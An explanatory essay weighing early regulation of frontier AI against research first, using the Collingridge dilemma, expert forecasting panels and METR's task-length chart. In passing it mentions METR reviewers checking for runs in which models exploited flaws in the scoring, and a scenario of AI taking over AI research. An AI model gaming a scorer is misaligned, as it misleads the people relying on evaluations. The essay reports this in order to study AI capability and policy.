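# Who understands where AI is heading, and whether to regulate before harms grow

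## The two arguments and the terms they use

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A single model can write software, answer medical questions and operate a web browser, whereas older AI programs each did one job. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, and companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading models, according to the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The trajectory of frontier AI is how fast its capabilities grow, in which kinds of work, and where that growth leads. Some people want governments to write rules for frontier AI now, before harms spread, while others want safety research to come first.

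In autumn 2026, AI was improving quickly but unevenly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new measurements for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. On tasks whose results a computer can check, gains were still exponential, with the measured quantity doubling at a steady pace, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

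METR had also examined whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, EconoTimes reported in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain, but it had no decisive evidence. Anthropic wrote in a share filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of the earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed that threshold.

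"The public" here means adults in general, the population that pollsters sample. "Elites" covers four groups with more influence over AI or more knowledge of it: experts, legislators, officials and company leaders. Their access to the facts differs a great deal. Company leaders see models before anyone else does, while outsiders see what the companies release. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The UN panel found that most governments in advanced economies also lack the technical staff to follow the changes. A poor grasp of where AI is heading can therefore come from inattention, missing expertise or secrecy, and each would need a different remedy.

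### The argument for early regulation

Preventive regulation means rules that governments make before a harm is widespread, on the basis of expected risk. Reactive regulation comes after a harm has occurred and someone has documented it. The argument for the preventive kind has five premises:

1. Frontier AI capabilities grow quickly.
2. Some harms grow with capability and use.
3. Laws take years.
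4. Some harms, and some dependencies on AI, are hard to undo.
5. Few people see this coming, so the pressure to act arrives late.

If all five hold, a government that waits for visible harm will act too late, and the delay will do more harm than it would with a slower technology. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, drew that conclusion when the UN panel's report came out in July 2026. UN News (2026) quotes him telling governments "do not wait". He argued that the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less influence governments and people will have over the outcome.

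The first three premises show only that rules will lag behind the technology, which is true of most rules. The fourth premise, irreversibility, makes that lag dangerous. If every harm were reversible, a late law could still put things right, though some people would have suffered in the meantime. The clearest example of irreversibility is the release of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the developer cannot recall such a model after release. They also describe a slower kind of lock-in, which arises because a few models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education. Repairing a fault in one of these models after deployment disrupts the applications that depend on it.

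*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives another reason to act on limited evidence. Border closures contain an epidemic best at the start, when officials know least about the disease, so the case for such a strong measure can weaken as officials learn more. The analogy fits harms that cascade from one system to another, but it fits poorly where harm accumulates slowly and a later rule would work about as well.

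The fifth premise combines two claims, that few people expect the growth and that their surprise delays political pressure. The first could be true and the second false, because a public badly informed about AI might still demand rules out of general unease.

### The arithmetic of delay

Suppose a quantity doubles every D months, and a law takes L months from first draft to enforcement. In those L months, the quantity doubles L/D times, so it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D). The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. A doubling time of twelve months would be a marked slowdown.

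| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | Growth in 24 months | Growth in 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8-fold | 64-fold | 512-fold |
| 7 months | about 3-fold | about 11-fold | about 35-fold |
| 12 months | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |

If a quantity doubles every four months rather than every seven, it will be about six times larger at the end of a two-year legislative process. Anyone who uses this argument therefore needs a good estimate of the doubling time and needs to say what is doubling. With a four-month doubling time, the quantity after one year is only an eighth of its final level, so a committee that checks on progress then will see little of what the law must eventually deal with.

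The delay also begins before the first draft, because evidence takes time to gather. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rests on research published before December 2025. If a legislator opened it a year after that cutoff, a quantity that doubles every four months would have grown eightfold in the meantime. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had begun to publish updates between editions of the report.

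None of this yet concerns harm, because several steps separate a 64-fold growth in task length from damage to anyone.

The first step is to infer capability from a measurement. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no true scale, unlike temperature, where each degree marks the same amount of extra heat. A score can double without the model being twice as good in any way that matters to a user. Models also do worse in practice than benchmarks suggest. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths inferred from benchmarks with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work models did there. At an 80% success rate, the inferred lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

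Use can lag behind the technology. The UN panel traces a path from technology through access, adoption and diffusion to economic outcomes, with costs, uncertainty and resistance slowing progress along it. Bengio and colleagues put weekly users at 700 million or more in February 2026, and the UN panel put them at over a billion in July. The two counts may not cover the same products, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that use is growing much more slowly than a doubling every four months.

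Finally, defenders can prevent some uses of AI from causing harm. AI helps both people who attack computer networks and people who protect them, and Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain which side will gain more. As an invented illustration, if harm grew only with the square root of capability, a 64-fold rise in capability would mean an eightfold rise in harm.

Harm can also grow faster than capability. A model that cannot help a novice make a weapon causes no harm of that kind, however much it improves, until it can. Once an image generator can fake a convincing photograph of a real person, harm can multiply through wider use alone. The second premise is therefore limited to "some harms", and each harm needs its own evidence.

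### The argument for research first

The counterargument starts from ignorance, and it has three premises:

1. The risks of frontier AI are poorly understood.
2. Rules written in ignorance misfire, and are hard to repeal.
3. Research can reduce the ignorance.

Few specialists would dispute the first. Bengio and colleagues write that developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and cannot give measurable assurances that it will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Even good test results before release are a weak guide to how a model will behave in the world.

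They support the second premise with an example. Some current rules decide which models carry extra duties by the amount of computing power used to train them. Developers have since learned to get better results by letting a finished model compute for longer over each answer, and a training threshold does not measure that gain. The rule was reasonable when it was written, but the technology changed. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), which discusses the work of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, points to older examples in early attempts to regulate the internet that reached too far. Maas doubts the wisdom of banning AI techniques, since most have both good and bad uses, and would have regulators look at capabilities. But the training threshold can also support the other side, because legislators who waited two more years might have picked another measure that became outdated just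 as quickly. The example most directly supports rules that are easy to revise.

The third premise must be that research reduces ignorance faster than new models add to it. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the safety report, did not think this was happening when the news site Transformer interviewed him for *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). He said that advances still came much faster than ways to manage their risks, and that this put the matter in policymakers' hands.

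"Research first" can mean two nearly opposite policies. One is research before rules, in which legislators wait while companies go on building, and AI capabilities keep doubling as fast as before for as long as the research takes. The other is research before capability, in which developers slow or stop that doubling by holding back more capable AI until safety research has caught up.

Under the second policy, a company that holds back alone loses ground to those that do not, and Bengio and colleagues see similar pressure between countries. Somebody would therefore have to make all the leading developers wait. If a government does this, research before capability is itself a drastic form of preventive regulation. Supporters of a pause therefore cannot rely on the premise that rules written in ignorance misfire without explaining why a pause would be an exception.

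### The Collingridge dilemma

The debate over when to regulate a technology is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, gave it its classic form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course but doesn't know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, the technology is entrenched, because other technologies, investments and habits have grown up around it and would have to change too. Those who argue for research first emphasize the early ignorance, while those who argue for early regulation emphasize the later entrenchment.

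Genus and Stirling show in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Collingridge also proposed ways to respond to the dilemma, which writers who cite it often leave out. He distrusted prediction and advised societies to prefer decisions that they could correct cheaply. One of his measures was "control cost", the cost of applying a remedy once a decision turns out to be wrong. He also listed the features that make a technology hard to steer: long lead times, large units, heavy capital needs and reliance on specialised infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise building systems, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

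Frontier AI partly fits the list. It needs a lot of capital and depends on special chips and vast data centres. But its lead times are short and companies replace their models often, which should make it easier to correct than a reactor. Open-weight release removes that advantage, because the old model stays in circulation.

Collingridge's test applies to laws as well as machines. A statute with a review date, or one that lets a regulator update a technical threshold, is easier to revise than one that only a new legislative majority can change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes two ways out of the dilemma. One is to use flexible rules of this kind, and the other is to study a technology's likely futures, and people's reactions to them, before the technology arrives.

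Collingridge also gave a reason to be cautious about research as the remedy. In the 1930s one authority dominated research on lead in the environment, and his findings set a limit for safe exposure that proved wrong. Collingridge blamed such failures partly on unequal funding for experts aligned with different interests, and partly on secrecy rules that shield important facts from criticism. Both conditions have close parallels in frontier AI, where the companies hold most of the evidence and design many of the tests.

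Some writers reject the framing. Adam Thierer, a policy researcher then at George Mason University, treats the dilemma as a restatement of the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to outrun law. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma* (2018), he objects that people who invoke the dilemma assume a technology should be controlled while it is young, when they ought to argue for that. The objection is fair to many who cite Collingridge, but less fair to Collingridge himself. Another approach is to ask where the dilemma has been hardest in practice. *Social Control of Technological Risks* includes technological capabilities that are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined among the difficult cases. General-purpose AI closely matches that description.

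### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* restates the problem for AI and calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the science and to information that developers don't share. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers. It makes no policy recommendations.

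The two dilemmas differ in the consequences of waiting. For Collingridge, waiting means losing control of the technology, because by then it has become hard to change. In the evidence dilemma, the consequence is mainly the harm that people suffer in the meantime. A government could act too late to prevent some of that harm and still act effectively, so claims of irreversibility need separate evidence.

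The UN panel uses the same term and considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". One reason to agree is that some rules produce the missing evidence. Lawmakers need little prior knowledge of which risks are real to require incident reports or legally protect employees who disclose dangers. Bengio and colleagues note that China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce such measures. These rules are preventive, but people who want research first have little reason to oppose them apart from the cost of compliance. The two sides disagree over rules that restrict what developers may build or release.

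Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, suggest another way to act without a forecast. They distinguish risk, where one can estimate an event's likelihood and severity, from uncertainty, where one cannot. For example, one can know that AI helps with certain cyberattacks without knowing how many more attacks an economy will suffer. They argue that under uncertainty, governments can reduce weak points, limit how far a harm spreads and keep their ability to adapt. These measures help against many harms at once, though they would do little about a system that people could no longer stop.

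Ten cases test the premises, several of them more than one.

| Case | Premise at stake |
|---|---|
| An expert panel's forecasts of 2025 | Few people see the growth coming: experts |
| The chart of AI task lengths | Capabilities grow quickly |
| Opinion polls | Few people see the growth coming, and pressure arrives late: the public |
| The knowledge of Congress and security officials | Few people see the growth coming: legislators and officials |
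| The AI agent break-ins of 2026 | Harms grow with capability, and the public learns of them late |
| AI-made sexual images | Harms grow with use, laws take years, and some harms are hard to undo |
| California's vetoed bill and the laws after it | Laws take years, and pressure to act arrives late |
| The EU AI Act | Rules written in ignorance misfire and are hard to repeal |
| Research before rules | The risks are poorly understood, and research can reduce the ignorance |
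| Research before capability, and the DNA precedent | Research can reduce the ignorance if developers wait for it |

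## What an expert panel forecast in 2025 and what happened by the end of 2026

Experts should have understood better than anyone in 2025 where AI was heading, so their forecasts are the hardest test of the premise that few people see the growth coming. Forecasts with a number and a date are also easier to check afterwards than general opinions about fast or slow progress. In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, began collecting such forecasts from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP).

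### Who the forecasters were

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report on the first three surveys in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They wanted the people a policymaker would be most likely to consult, so they invited highly cited computer scientists, leading economists, staff of AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. In all, 339 experts completed at least one survey. Policy researchers were the largest group, at 119. Of the 76 industry experts, 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

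The institute put the same questions to 60 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts in public tournaments, and to 1,400 members of the American public. Most of the public group had already taken part in long research projects, so they were probably more attentive than the average adult, even though the researchers weighted their answers to match the population.

The experts who agreed to take part also differed from those who did not. About 28% of participants had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk, compared with 14% of the people invited. Staff of the leading AI labs were underrepresented, making up 8% of participants but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results hardly changed.

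Each survey has five or six questions, written rules for deciding the answers later, and prizes for accuracy. For a quantity such as a test score, forecasters give a median, which they think the outcome is equally likely to be above or below, and an upper and lower quartile. "The median expert" is the one whose answer is in the middle when the institute ranks all the experts' answers.

### FrontierMath

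One of LEAP's first questions was about FrontierMath, a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Tier 1 problems are close to the level of a top undergraduate, Tier 3 problems require a specialist, and Tier 4, added later, is harder still. LEAP asked only about Tiers 1 to 3, and the best model at the time had solved 19% of those problems.

| By the end of | Median expert | Median member of the public | Outcome |
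|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 31% | 27% | 40.7% |
| 2027 | 55% | 38% | open |
| 2030 | 75% | 50% | open |

The 2025 outcome, reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, was above the central forecasts of at least three-quarters of the experts. But it was not very surprising, since the median expert had given a one-in-four chance of a score above 41.3%. A change in the test may have raised the score. Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem from November 2025, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*.

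The best-known result of 2026 was on Tier 4, which LEAP had left out. OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model scored 98% on the tier, or all but about one of its 43 problems. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that by September AI models had solved every problem in the tier at least once and Epoch AI had declared it saturated. A year earlier, several LEAP forecasters had cited Tier 4 scores below 10% as a reason to doubt that AI would soon do serious mathematics. Because Tiers 1 to 3 are easier, a model that solves nearly all of Tier 4 has very probably also passed the level that the median expert expected for 2030.

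The official answer to LEAP's question could still be lower. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a new version of the test that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 123 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and removed five more. LEAP's rules call for the April 2025 version, which still contains the errors. If all 128 faulty problems made the grader reject correct answers, a perfect mathematician would score 57%, below the experts' 75%. Some of the errors were probably harmless, so the actual maximum is uncertain.

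Scores from before June 2026 therefore probably understate what models could do. Epoch AI, which made the test, had underestimated its error rate. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, from October 2025, it treated a 10% error rate as a cautious assumption. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, also has exclusive access to some of the problems, which is another reason to look for evidence outside the benchmark.

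### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. By mid-2025 mathematicians had solved one. LEAP asked whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, another. The median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers and one of the six remaining Millennium Prize Problems. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that Alpöge had found it with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day.

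LEAP's question remains formally open until the Clay Institute reports that someone has found a solution. Five mathematicians would then judge whether the AI's part was original, important and unlikely without AI. Many sceptics on the panel had relied on the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication, but the Institute could report a solution well before any award.

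In the panel's written reasons, one mathematician said that the AI of 2025 seemed unable to do creative work of this kind at all. A more optimistic panellist picked out the Riemann hypothesis as especially well suited to exploration with AI. Many of the optimists relied mainly on a hint from Google DeepMind that it was close to solving a different problem, on the equations of fluid flow. They were right to expect an early result, but it came on a problem other than the one DeepMind had hinted at.

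### Scoring a surprise

The Brier score measures how far a forecast probability was from what happened. It is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. If the Clay Institute confirms the proof and AI's role in it by the end of 2027, the median expert's 10% will score (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81. The 20% for 2030 will score 0.64 and the 60% for 2040 will score 0.16. All three forecasts are about the same event, so they are not three separate mistakes.

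A 10% forecast may have been sensible despite its poor score of 0.81. If the true chance of an event is q, a forecaster who says p will score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² on average, which is lowest when p equals q. The rule therefore rewards people for stating what they believe. Someone who correctly gives events a 10% chance will score 0.81 one time in ten and 0.01 the other nine times, for an average of 0.09. If none of the events a forecaster put at 10% ever happened, the forecasts would be too high.

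The surprise is still evidence for the bolder forecasts. The boldest tenth of LEAP's experts gave the proof at least a 44.5% chance by 2027, about four and a half times the median expert's estimate. A reader who had trusted the two views equally should now favour the bolder one by about 4.5 to 1. That is a substantial shift, but a longer record is needed to establish which view is more reliable.

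In May 2026 OpenAI also announced that AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can recur among points in a plane. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, again found with Claude. Adamczewski and Bloom list these results in *FrontierMath Erdős*, then ask how often such attempts fail, citing the mathematician Terence Tao's point that people announce their successes but not their failures.

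Adamczewski and Bloom measured AI's success rate on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, giving five AIs $300 to spend on each problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them and the other four solved none. AI had done better in a controlled test in June, when the best model correctly answered six or seven of ten research-level questions (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

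These results are compatible with the Riemann proof, because a single success on any of six problems, at any cost and with human guidance, satisfies LEAP's question. The experts underestimated the best that AI would achieve. The Erdős test measures what AI achieves routinely on a small budget, and its results still give some support to the sceptics' doubts about creative mathematics.

### Hard programming problems

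In LEAP's fourth survey, which ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, experts forecast AI scores on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected the best model to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. The institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

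A reader's comment below the post makes the result look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. Earlier models had each solved one problem, but not the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. With so few problems, chance can easily move a score by 12 percentage points. Even three correct answers would have made 20%, which is above the forecast for 2026. The forecast for 2030 is more open to criticism, because it allowed five years for a gain that one new model delivered within weeks.

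### An earlier tournament and a bolder crowd

Forecasters had underestimated AI progress before. In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters debated and forecast threats to humanity and nearer milestones in AI. Both groups underestimated progress on three tests: competition mathematics, exam questions from many subjects, and reading comprehension of long texts. Superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

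Readers of the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, made better forecasts than the expert panel. Around the end of 2024, the site asked them to forecast the coming year, and 421 people answered. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, much sooner than most experts did.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
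|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

This crowd's forecast for FrontierMath was nearly exact, although it came months before LEAP's experts gave their 31%. The two groups started from different scores. The AI Digest's figures included a 24% score for OpenAI's o3, while LEAP showed its panel Epoch AI's own 19% for a different model. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

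The crowd's forecasts of OpenAI's risk ratings were less reliable. It gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk, a 65% chance that it would raise the one for their ability to act autonomously, and a 30% chance for the one covering help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, and their average of about 0.26 is slightly worse than the 0.25 anyone would have scored by answering 50% each time.

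Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421, expected fast progress but still underestimated it. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that by the end of the year the best model would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a human expert about 24 hours. By March Cotra had written that this forecast was much too low.

### When the experts expect AGI

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens,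 the median forecast for the year was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

Those dates assume that AGI arrives this century. If we treat the median figures as one person's beliefs, the chance of AGI by 2050 is half of the 80% chance that it arrives this century, or 40%. On the same assumption, experts gave a one-in-four chance of arrival by 2039, or 20% overall. So a government that treats 2050 as the experts' date for AGI ignores a sizeable chance that it will come much sooner.

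Respondents also forecast METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, already above the public's forecast and close to the other two.

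The median expert forecast that a model would reach eight hours in 2030, while the median superforecaster said 2028 and the median member of the public said 2037. Growth from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would be about one and a quarter doublings, each lasting more than three years. At the UN panel's pace of four to seven months per doubling, growth from 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 would reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. Either the experts expected a sharp slowdown or they did not work out what the trend implied.

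### Company leaders and the AI Futures Project

Company leaders have named much earlier dates, several of which Murphy and colleagues collected. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during Donald Trump's second presidential term, which ends in January 2029. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a longer estimate of five to ten years.

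The AI Futures Project, a research group, is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities then surge. When co-author Eli Lifland took part in the 2025 debate over timelines, his median forecast for AGI was around 2031. That is two decades before the LEAP experts' date, but part of the gap comes from different definitions. Altman could consider a system AGI long before it beat a top professional in every office occupation at an acceptable cost.

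These leaders have inside knowledge, but they also have products and shares to sell, and some of their forecasts have failed. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would exceed any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. At the end of 2025 the best model failed more than a quarter of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document.

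The labour market has also changed less than some of them warned. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America, although the period Amodei gave runs until 2030. The economist Jason Furman wrote that month that signs of productivity gains from AI were "debatable and not large". LEAP's experts had expected a milder effect, with white-collar jobs growing 2% between 2025 and 2030 instead of the 6.8% the recent trend would give. Their caution has so far proved more accurate on the economy than on mathematics.

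### The disputed scenario question

The most quoted comparison between LEAP's experts and company leaders rests on a flawed question. Murphy and colleagues described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-winning novels, finds new cancer cures and outperforms every freelance programmer. The launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the survey had asked experts what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match in 2030, not how likely each scenario was.

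Critics pointed out in the comments that an expected share of votes is not a probability. An expert who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid" and everyone else "moderate" would answer 23%, while thinking it impossible for "rapid" to come first. An expert who saw a 23% chance that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and otherwise expected nobody to, would give the same answer. This flaw makes the figure hard to interpret, but it doesn't show whether the figure is too high or too low.

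On the same question, the public's average for rapid progress was 26%, above the experts' 23% and the superforecasters' 14%. But across 68 forecasts with a clear direction, the public predicted slower progress than experts in 71% and faster progress in 21%.

### How much the experts understood

The experts were mostly right about the direction of change but expected it to come later than it did, at least for mathematics, programming and task length. Between the first and eighth surveys, the experts who answered both raised their average estimate of AI's impact by 2040 by 0.2 of a level, on a scale that ranks technologies from minor inventions to events that alter the planet. The superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39 and the public by 0.07. These changes are small after nine months of surprises, although a model can do very well on tests without changing society as much.

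The experts also disagreed with one another. This disagreement accounts for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty. One expert called the rapid scenario "unhinged", while a quarter of the panel gave at least even odds that a Millennium Prize Problem would be solved by 2030. Some experts did foresee the growth, but an official who asked only for the median would have missed their forecasts.

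In the ninth survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031. For anyone deciding whether to regulate, the early end of the range matters more than the middle, because a law that takes three years to pass would have to be drafted by 2028 to be in force by 2031.

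## The chart of AI task lengths and why exponential growth is misjudged

The task lengths that LEAP's experts tried to forecast come from a chart METR first published in March 2025. Researchers, investors and journalists have reposted it so often that many call it "the METR graph". A Google DeepMind engineer quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* thinks it introduced many people to the idea that AI will matter a great deal. The chart is also the main numerical evidence for the premise that AI capabilities grow quickly.

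### How METR builds the chart

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice. The time horizon is meant to express AI capability in a familiar unit, human working time.

First, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task as fast as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, since 1 × 4 = 2 × 2. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.

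Next, METR runs each model on the same tasks, usually six times per task, with software that lets the model use tools. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs where the model exploited a flaw in the scoring.

METR then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. One way to write it is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time for a task, p(t) is the model's chance of success, and h and b are numbers that METR fits to the data. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The number b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, which works out at h / 4^(1/b).

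Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. On a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same height, steady exponential growth is a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time.

Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works alone for two hours, as is commonly thought. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so it is also a common mistake to assume that a model with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task.

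### How fast the horizon has doubled

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubled about every seven months among models released between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026 METR enlarged its test from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares results from the old and new tests.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged test | Growth per year, enlarged test |
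|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 197 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Growth is faster among newer models, but the measured rate also depends on the choice of tasks. On the enlarged test, which covers mostly the same models as the original, METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

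In its update of 20 November 2026, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year.

The horizons are less certain than the trend. The first five rows below come from *Time Horizon 1.1*, and the last from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
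|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last interval is so wide because the test had few tasks left that the best models could not do. METR had also measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks. Small choices in the analysis therefore had a larger effect on the results. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In May, when it added Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

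METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, mainly using information from Anthropic and a different test, in which models try to speed up the training of a small language model. It judged the model substantially better than its predecessor at tasks with checkable results, but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit the summary of this assessment before METR approved it.

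### Errors in the horizons and errors in the trend

A reanalysis from late November 2026, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), tested how much these weaknesses matter. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, although that figure may come from a couple of attempts or a guess. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

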